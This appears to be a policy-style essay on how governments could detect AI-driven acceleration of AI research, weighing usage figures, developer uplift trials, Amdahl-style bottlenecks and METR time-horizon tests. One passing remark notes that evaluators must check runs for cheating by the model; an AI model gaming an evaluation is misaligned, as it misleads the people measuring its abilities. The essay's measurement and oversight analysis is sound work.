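The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, although Claude had not become less capable. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggested that the newcomers had changed the mix of sessions and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. A company that hires many new researchers could see its usage figures dip for a similar reason.

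People also seem to give Claude more autonomy as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without their approval of each step in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who were keen on automation from the start are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have switched from checking every step to intervening when something went wrong.

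Low use can also mean that a model isn't good enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. An employer who kept such tasks away from the models would have judged them correctly and shouldn't be called a slow adopter. In such a case, the high test score is misleading because it suggests an ability that the model doesn't yet have in practice.

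A company could distinguish slow adoption from a model's lack of ability by giving its researchers one model, keeping their tools fixed, and tracking their use for several months. If they gave the model more of the same kinds of work over that time, the increase would come from adoption. A jump on the day a new model arrived would point to greater ability. The smooth rise in Claude Code's longest turns provides a rough version of this test, since the users and the product were also changing.

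Anthropic's description of the gap is also out of date. METR later found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Usage has risen too, so the gap may no longer be what it was in the winter of 2025–26.

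### Adoption inside the companies

Most Claude Code users do not build AI models. Researchers at AI companies get new models sooner than the public does, and they have colleagues who can fix the tools when they break. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that use of coding agents was growing faster among the company's researchers than on its other teams. An average over all staff could therefore understate use in the work that a government most wants to watch.

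Internal use of a model can begin months before public use. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview about three months before the general public could use a model of its class. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much more they produced with the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* dates its release to 7 April. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as the first public model of the same class.

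A new model can spread quickly because much of the preparation carries over from the last one. In early 2025, Anthropic's engineers had to learn how to work with a coding agent. A year later they already had the agent, the permissions and the habits, so switching to a better model might take little more than changing a setting. They would still need to find out which new tasks they could trust it with, which could take days or weeks for tasks that are easy to check.

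Handing over whole projects probably takes longer. The share of work led by AI at Anthropic rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Adoption took up to five months if the models available in March could already have led a quarter of the work, but only weeks if that ability arrived with the July models. The published figures fit either account, so the invented company's four-month adoption delay is possible but may be too long.

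If researchers adopt a new model quickly, people outside the companies could see usage rise before they see test results, which reverses the usual order of the two signals. Suppose a company gives a new model to its researchers on 1 March and releases it on 1 June, and outside evaluators can test it only after release. The government could see a sharp rise in weekly usage figures in March but would get the first outside test result in June at the earliest, even though the model was capable before anyone used it. To get the earlier signal from tests, the government would need results on unreleased models, either from the company or from evaluators with access to them.

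### Models held back from staff

A usage trigger cannot detect a model that nobody is using. A company might keep a finished model from its staff while it checks for safety problems, or because it lacks the computers to run it for everyone. In the meantime, its usage figures reflect older models.

For example, AI leads 26% of a company's research work. The company finishes a much better model on 1 January but holds it back until 1 April. Its staff already have the necessary tools, and AI's share rises to 60% almost at once. The government has set a trigger at 50%, and to smooth out noise, the company reports an average over the previous 90 days. On day *d* after deployment,

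reported share = 26 + (60 − 26) × *d* / 90

The reported share reaches 50% on day 64, in early June. If publication takes another two weeks, the trigger fires in mid-June, about eleven weeks after AI began to lead most of the research. A capability test in January could have given three months' notice of the deployment.

Reporting the latest week instead of a 90-day average would remove most of the eleven weeks, but it would give no notice before April because usage had not yet changed. The usage trigger is accurate during those months, since a model that nobody uses does not speed up research. But the government gets less warning than it would have if adoption had been gradual, with the share climbing from 26% to 35% and then 45% before reaching 50%.

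Companies can also choose to slow adoption. Anthropic expects its usage figures to shift if AI developers coordinate to slow down. A company close to a trigger could also restrict what its staff may delegate to AI, to keep the reported share low while its models continue to improve. The trigger would then have done some good if the aim is to slow research. But the company could lift the restriction in a day, and the government could not tell from the usage figures how much AI's share would rise afterward.

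## Why heavy use can come before any speed-up

Heavy use of AI speeds up research only if the use produces uplift and the uplift produces acceleration, and neither step is certain. People often take a high usage figure as proof that AI is having an effect, because a company seems unlikely to hand over so much work without some benefit. Most of the experimental evidence on uplift comes from software developers.

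### Developers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on the open-source projects in the trial. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. On tasks with AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, and its measure was

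change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Earlier studies counted lines of code or code changes, which can rise when people write longer code or split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the random assignment.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers were free not to use AI even on tasks where it was allowed, so the slowdown came from tools they had chosen to use.

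The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even in 2025, it applied to people who knew their code very well but were often new to the tool (only 44% had used Cursor before). The confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer. A more durable finding is that people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points.

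### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, but by February it no longer trusted the results. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero.

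The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, even though METR offered $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and the cut probably put some people off as well. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

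An experiment can miss a large effect if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to 20, a 47% reduction. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured effect is zero. One participant described avoiding tasks much like the tenth.

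METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "very weak evidence" for how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Like any reanalysis of these data, it could not account for tasks that developers never submitted.

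Developers' reliance on AI had grown faster than the evidence that it sped them up. A usage survey of these developers would have found some who refused to work without AI, while METR's experiment could not rule out that AI made no difference to their speed. Heavy use also makes the effect of AI harder to measure, because a trial needs people willing to work without it.

Experience with agents matters too. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a more recent trial, in which industry developers tried an AI agent on robotics tasks over two days. The agent did not help them finish more tasks, finish sooner or produce solutions that worked better. It did worst on the tasks most similar to those a language model had handled in the team's earlier, cleaner tests. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in code quality and readability narrowed from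 the first day to the second. Engineers at an AI company have much more practice, so the result is a poor guide to how much agents help them. It may be a better guide to the first weeks with an unfamiliar kind of tool, when usage can climb steeply.

Gains also tend to shrink as the measure moves further from writing code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a study by Demirer and colleagues in which AI tools were associated with larger gains in commits (saved changes to code) than in projects or releases. Developers released more new applications, but total use did not rise to match. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, cites Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers. Individual gains had persisted to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than the gains. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers,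 Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature. They concluded that AI coding assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

### What "four times as productive" means

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. The card reported that technical staff in the March poll estimated they were around four times as productive as they would be without AI.

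Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that a fourfold uplift could answer several different questions. Redwood, an AI safety research group, distinguished these among others:

- How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to get as much done as it does now?
- How many times more staff would the company need, without AI?
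- How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI?

The answers can differ widely. Suppose an engineer works a 40-hour week with AI, and the same work would have taken 160 hours by hand. Her uplift is fourfold by the last question. But 100 of those 160 hours would have gone to charts and small tools that she made only because AI made them quick to produce. They added almost nothing to the research. Without AI, she would have skipped them and done the rest in 60 hours, so her uplift is 60/40, or 1.5, by the first question.

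Redwood called its answer to the first question "serial labor acceleration" and guessed, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55 at Anthropic. It thought well-informed employees would also put the figure nearer 1.5 than 4. Redwood did not measure its number, but Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it worded its own question.

A larger survey supports the distinction. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and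 was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was not representative (only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied), and the answers on value are self-reports.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major contribution to research. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If staff take up a new model quickly, a usage trigger is likely to fire in those same early weeks.

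### The bottleneck formula

A researcher can use AI constantly and still gain little, because the work that AI does not speed up soon takes most of the time. Let the original work take one unit of time. AI takes over a share *p* of that time and does it *s* times as fast, so this part now takes *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

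overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

| Share of original time AI takes over (*p*) | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

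When AI takes over half of the work, even an infinitely fast model can only double the pace. A tenfold speed-up on AI's share is also generous. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff and estimated that the agent made their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. Because these figures cover only tasks for which the staff had used Claude Code, they are estimates of *s* and would be misleading as estimates of the overall speed-up.

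The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of whatever has become faster, and a researcher who can run ten analyses in the time one used to take may learn something from the extra nine. If so, the true gain is higher than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out the time people spend instructing the model and checking its output, unless *s* already includes it.

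### Why the share of code is not *p*

Anthropic's 80% figure for merged code is a share of the lines that exist now, while *p* is a share of the time that the original work took. Using 80% as *p* would give an overall speed-up of 3.6 if AI were ten times as fast, but the true *p* could be much lower. Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, as she always has, and now also has AI write 4,000 lines of tools that she would never have bothered to make. AI writes 80% of her code but has taken over none of her original work, so *p* is zero.

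Coding is also only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time, and AI did 80% of the coding, *p* would be 0.4. With *s* at 10, the speed-up would be 1.6.

Redwood Research made a similar point about an even higher share, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. One reader replied that this could only be true if the quality of committed code had fallen a lot, because developers at good companies are responsible for whatever they submit. The reply is somewhat persuasive for merged code, which has usually been reviewed, but correct code can still be unimportant.

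Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued for a higher figure by starting from the amount of code instead of AI's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa used a standard economic model of production, in which

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. He set β at one half and assumed that AI did nothing for the other work. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output per researcher.

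The estimated uplift depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved time from coding to other research as coding got easier. Merging eight times as much code in fewer hours would then require a much larger speed-up per hour of coding, about 23-fold in one of Kwa's cases, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers would have moved time into coding, so a speed-up of about fourfold per hour would be enough, and the uplift would be 3.07.

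The bottleneck formula assumes the extreme case, in which code cannot substitute for any other input. Each piece of research then needs a fixed amount of code, so if coding took up half of researchers' time, making it instant would double both the research and the code. On that assumption, code could not rise eightfold unless each line now contributes less to research than before.

A line of code written with AI may well be worth less than one written without it. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, and they added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when it was allowed. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in output per person by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4-fold. A version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubted that long-winded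 code explained most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in the spring. Other possible explanations he listed were that some of the code is barely useful and that some researchers write code because they enjoy it. His central estimate of the uplift was 2.5, and others at METR disagreed.

Kwa's and Redwood's estimates differ mainly in how much value they assign to the extra code, and Anthropic has published no measure of that value. Kwa makes a good case that uplift was well above one by mid-2026. His case for a figure above two is weaker, because a moderate discount for quality would bring the estimate down to two.

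The share of research and development that AI leads is closer to *p* because it covers more than code, but a trigger that counts only this share can miss much of the time saved. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's August figures (26% led by AI, about 64% collaborative and 10% neither) were shares of the original work time, and that AI makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the collaborative work twice as fast. The work would then take 0.10 + 0.64/2 + 0.26/10, or about 0.45, of the original time, which is a speed-up of 2.2. Collaboration would save 0.32 of the original time and AI-led work 0.23, so the trigger would miss the larger saving.

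### From uplift to acceleration

Promising ideas need large tests, and compute for those tests is limited. For this reason, Anthropic estimated that its fourfold uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast. It estimated that doubling the pace this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold.

Redwood Research calculated a much lower requirement. Like Cotra, it combined labour and experiment compute, but with slightly more weight on labour:

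research progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

where labour means how fast the staff work. Four times the labour with the same compute gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times the research progress. In Redwood's view, research of this kind produces about two thirds of AI progress, and the other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. Overall progress is therefore (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. By the same calculation, a doubling takes labour that is 5.3 times as fast.

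Much of the gap between 5.3 and 40 could come from the exponent on labour, for which Redwood considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, doubling overall progress would take about 3.7 times the labour, and at 0.3 it would take about 21 times. Anthropic's 40 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, just outside that range. Anthropic did not publish its calculation, so it may have used a different model. Redwood also suggested that the staff poll might mostly capture impressions, in which case a 40 on the poll's scale need not mean that labour is 40 times as fast.

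Published thresholds for "a doubling" can also refer to different quantities. Kwa used the same exponents as Redwood but got 3.5 instead of 5.3, because he calculated what would double research progress alone, without the contribution from larger training runs.

Substituting the bottleneck formula into Redwood's calculation shows how acceleration depends on AI's share of the work. With *s* at 10 and compute fixed, taking over 50% of the original work gives an uplift of 1.8 but an acceleration of only about 1.3. Acceleration rises to about 1.7 at 80% and reaches 2 at about 90%. These figures depend on rough constants, but acceleration is lower than uplift for any exponent below one.

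However, compute does not stay fixed. Kwa assumed that it triples every year, which by the same exponents raises research output about 1.6-fold a year even without further uplift from AI. This growth is on top of any help from AI.

The benefit of handing work to a new model also takes time to appear, because it shows up in capability scores only when the next model is ready. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's own scores could reflect only help from earlier models, because it had not yet contributed to a successor. It gave this as one reason why the rise in its capability index did not show that Mythos Preview would double the pace of progress. Redwood Research thought this reasoning was backward, since if weaker models had already caused an acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one. Redwood's objection seems right if earlier models did cause an acceleration, but Anthropic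 had also interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had given them little help.

### When a usage trigger would fire

A trigger on merged code could have fired long before AI was doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that AI already wrote at least 70% of its code in January 2026, so a trigger at 70% would have fired by then. In April, Anthropic still estimated that AI was less than doubling its pace of progress. The company made this estimate itself and had an interest in staying below its safety threshold. Still, the 1,000-line example shows how AI could write that much of the code with little or no acceleration.

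The invented company's trigger, set at half of research work, would also fire early if that share measured *p*. By the rough calculation above, the company's research would then be only about 1.3 times as fast, and it would become twice as fast once AI had taken over about 90% of the work. The amount of warning depends on how quickly the share rises from 50% to 90%. At Anthropic, the AI-led share rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August, and at that rate the rise would take nearly ten months. With a much better model, it could take weeks. The share could also stop at 60%, which would make the trigger a false alarm.

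The last part of the climb has the largest effect. With *s* at 10, a rise in *p* from 0 to 0.1 lifts uplift from 1 to 1.1, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts it from 3.6 to 5.3. For a small change,

change in speed-up ≈ (1 − 1/*s*) × (speed-up)² × change in *p*

so one percentage point adds about 0.01 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.25 when *p* is 0.9. Limited compute weakens the effect but does not reverse it. In Redwood's model, the first ten points speed up overall progress by about 4%, and the ten points from 80% to 90% speed it up by about 19%.

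Measurement errors also matter more as AI's share of the work rises. An error of three percentage points hardly matters at 10%. At 90%, it means the speed-up could be anywhere from 4.6 to 6.1 times, and a model that grades its own company's work could easily be off by that much. A government watching for the final rise would do better to track the share of work that people still do, because a halving is easier to recognise when that share falls from 20% to 10% than when AI's share rises from 80% to 90%.

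Research can also speed up while usage stays the same. Suppose AI already does 90% of the original work, and a new model does that part 100 times as fast instead of 10 times. The overall speed-up rises from 5.3 times to 9.2 times, but a metric that records only AI's share of the work stays at 90%.

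## Why capability tests can give advance notice

AI must be able to do a task before it can speed up research by doing it. If evaluators can measure this ability before a company's staff use it, a trigger based on the test can fire before research accelerates. If scores also rise along a steady trend, evaluators can estimate when the trigger will fire, which gives even earlier notice.

A test made only of long tasks can miss ways that AI speeds up research. A model that fails every eight-hour task may still manage most ten-minute tasks, and an engineer who splits up her work and gives the model the pieces it can do may finish faster. Low scores on long tasks are therefore good evidence that AI cannot do research alone, but weaker evidence that it cannot speed up people. Chan and colleagues propose a comparison that would cover both cases by giving the same research tasks to people alone,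 AI alone, and people working with AI. It costs much more than an ordinary test because each round needs skilled participants.

Testing a model before staff adopt it is feasible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical evaluation, in which METR connects the model to suitable tools, tries it on a few practice tasks, and then runs it six times on every task in the main set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the work takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and reviewers must check for cheating by the model.

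### What the research tests ask of a model

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. Each of its seven tasks provides a working program, some powerful processors and a score to improve. In one task, an AI agent must repair a small language model whose table of word representations is in the wrong order. In another, it must use small training runs to predict the best setup for a much larger one. In METR's first results, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and scored slightly higher at eight hours.

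Those results are now out of date. METR includes five of the tasks in its larger time-horizon set, where it scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR (2026) compared two Anthropic models, released about two and a half months apart, on four of those five tasks.

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to chat | 0% | 100% |
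| Get an older model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best setup for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair the word representations | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 had already passed every attempt at the fifth.

OpenAI made two other well-known tests. MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate machine-learning models. The AI has to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions, and it earns a medal if its result would have won one against the human entrants. In OpenAI's first trial, the best system earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions. In PaperBench (2025), the AI has to reproduce 20 research papers by writing the code from scratch and rerunning the experiments. The best system at its launch scored 21%. Both figures are for models that are now several generations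 old. Later scores on such tests need careful interpretation because, as Chan and colleagues point out, material from Kaggle and published papers can end up in a model's training data.

These three tests mostly measure engineering and leave out much of what a research leader does, such as deciding which question deserves six months of work. Developers and evaluators have since added longer and vaguer tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours, and the model completed two. The article infers that the model's 50% time horizon probably exceeded 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to support that inference. A model with an even chance on each task would pass at least two half the time, and a model with a one-in-four chance would do so about 16% of the time.

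The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Calculating a time horizon

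Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a score of 60% means little to someone who has not seen the questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which measures AI ability by how long tasks take humans.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took two hours and eight hours, the mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The participants are new to the project, so a task's length is closer to the time a new employee would need than to the time the person who wrote the code would need.

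Next, METR runs the AI model on each task several times and records whether each attempt passes. The third step fits a curve to these results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

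The last step is to read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Two hypothetical models, both with *h* at four hours, show why it matters:

| Task length | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 0.5 |
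|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

Both models have a four-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the first has a horizon of one hour and the second only 15 minutes. An employer who can't easily check the work would much prefer the first.

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

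METR's estimates rose quickly from the summer of 2025:

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

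The last figure comes from the updated set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure from a report in The Information and adds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Extending the trend

If a time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches a threshold is

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

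The invented company's test trigger fires when a model's time horizon reaches one working week, or 40 hours. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, so 40 hours was three doublings away. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the trigger would fire in August 2027. *METR Time Horizons* estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months from METR's January 2026 data, and at that rate the trigger would fire in October 2026.

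The faster trend turned out to be roughly right, and a government that relied on it could have had most of a year to prepare. But it was hard to know at the time which trend to trust, because the faster one rested on few models and might have reflected a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of anything above about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

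Doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. But it does change the date on which a trigger fires. An error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would move that date by a little over four months at the recent pace.

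Some doublings in task length are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the length of 228 tasks with their difficulty for 26 AI models. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were advancing through the two-to-30-minute range would exaggerate their progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which makes an extrapolation from five hours more defensible, at least as far as the longest tasks in the data.

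Scores on other tests also rose early. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Anthropic's capability index turned upwards that October, so a trigger set at 40% would have fired a few months before the acceleration that METR later measured. This is only weak evidence for tests, because the threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, and in 2023 there was no particular reason to choose 40% over 20% or 80%.

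### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A low score on a capability test can justify waiting. If a model fails nearly all the tasks that independent research requires, even though evaluators have tried properly to get good work out of it, the government has grounds to believe that fully automated research is not imminent. A saturated test, on which the best models all score near the top, can no longer provide that evidence.

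The fitted curve shows how quickly the horizon estimate loses precision. Suppose a test has 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and β is 1. The horizon is then 16 hours times the number of passes divided by the number of failures.

| Tasks passed | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 31 | 15 hours |
| 16 of 31 | 17 hours |
| 29 of 31 | 232 hours |
| 30 of 31 | 480 hours |
| 31 of 31 | no upper limit |

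In the middle of the range, one extra pass raises the estimate by two hours. Near the top, it more than doubles it.

METR ran into this problem in 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Three weeks later it published the estimate for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

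At that end of the scale, the estimated time horizon depends as much on the choice of method as on the model. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the results were better, because the fitted curve fell more steeply without a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop only showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

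*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon by converting the model's rise on Anthropic's capability index into doublings of the time horizon. The result was 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval. This doesn't settle what the model's time horizon is, because the conversion assumes that the index and time horizons were still related as before, and METR's tasks were too short to check that.

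For a trigger set at 40 hours, the intervals for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview extend well below and well above the threshold. A government that acted on the central estimate would have waited until the longer tasks arrived in November. If it acted as soon as it could no longer rule out 40 hours, it would have started in February at the latest. The nine-month difference comes entirely from how the government treats uncertainty, which it would have to decide before the results come in.

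METR's longer tasks appeared on 20 November, more than six months after its warning. During that gap, METR's team at Anthropic concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public time-horizon test could not have ruled out that acceleration while it was happening.

New tasks would solve the problem if evaluators could make them fast enough. But having three people attempt a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid work, and the required task length doubles whenever the models' horizon does. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, timing the same number of tasks would cost about ten times as much after a year. Researchers can instead estimate how long a task takes, which is cheaper but less accurate, and they already do this more often for long tasks than for short ones.

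Developers have turned to other evidence in the meantime. Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that all of its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. In April 2026, it drew on an informal staff poll to argue that Mythos Preview was not doubling the pace of progress. Its use of the poll later became part of a dispute over the company's safety threshold. A government in the same position would also have to rely on surveys and usage figures, despite their delays and inflated estimates.

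### Unreleased models

Tests of public models can miss the models that matter most. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. When it posted the Mythos Preview estimate in May, it had published none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In March, when Anthropic polled its staff about their work with Mythos Preview, the longest published horizon was 12 hours, for Opus 4.6. Anyone watching METR's chart was therefore at least five weeks behind the company's researchers.

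A government that can test only public models could lower its threshold to account for their lag behind internal ones. If companies use a model internally for three months before the public gets one as good, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of the best public model. A 40-hour threshold for internal models then corresponds to about 22 hours for public ones.

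The correction works only while the delay stays the same. A company that stops releasing its best models can keep improving them privately while its public scores barely change, and a company that makes a sudden jump will be further ahead than an estimate based on the average. Evaluators who test new models inside the company do not need the correction.

### How near is near

Even a timely and accurate score has to be linked to the event it is supposed to predict. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmark results can show that the automation of AI research is getting closer without showing how far off it is. Real research has unclear goals, takes longer than benchmark tasks and depends on other people's projects. Nobody knows what time horizon is enough to make up for those differences.

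*METR Time Horizons* suggested in early 2026 that companies might roughly double the speed of their research once models had six-month time horizons, which it expected in early 2028. By October 2026, METR judged that the pace of Anthropic's progress had already doubled, with AI probably causing most of the change. The best public models could then do tasks of about a week, so a trigger set at six months would have missed the speed-up. The guess was about 26 times too high, since six months is about 26 working weeks. That is 4.7 doublings, or 17 months at the recent pace. Anthropic's internal models were better than the public ones and AI did not cause the whole speed-up, but a lead of three months explains little of a 17-month gap.

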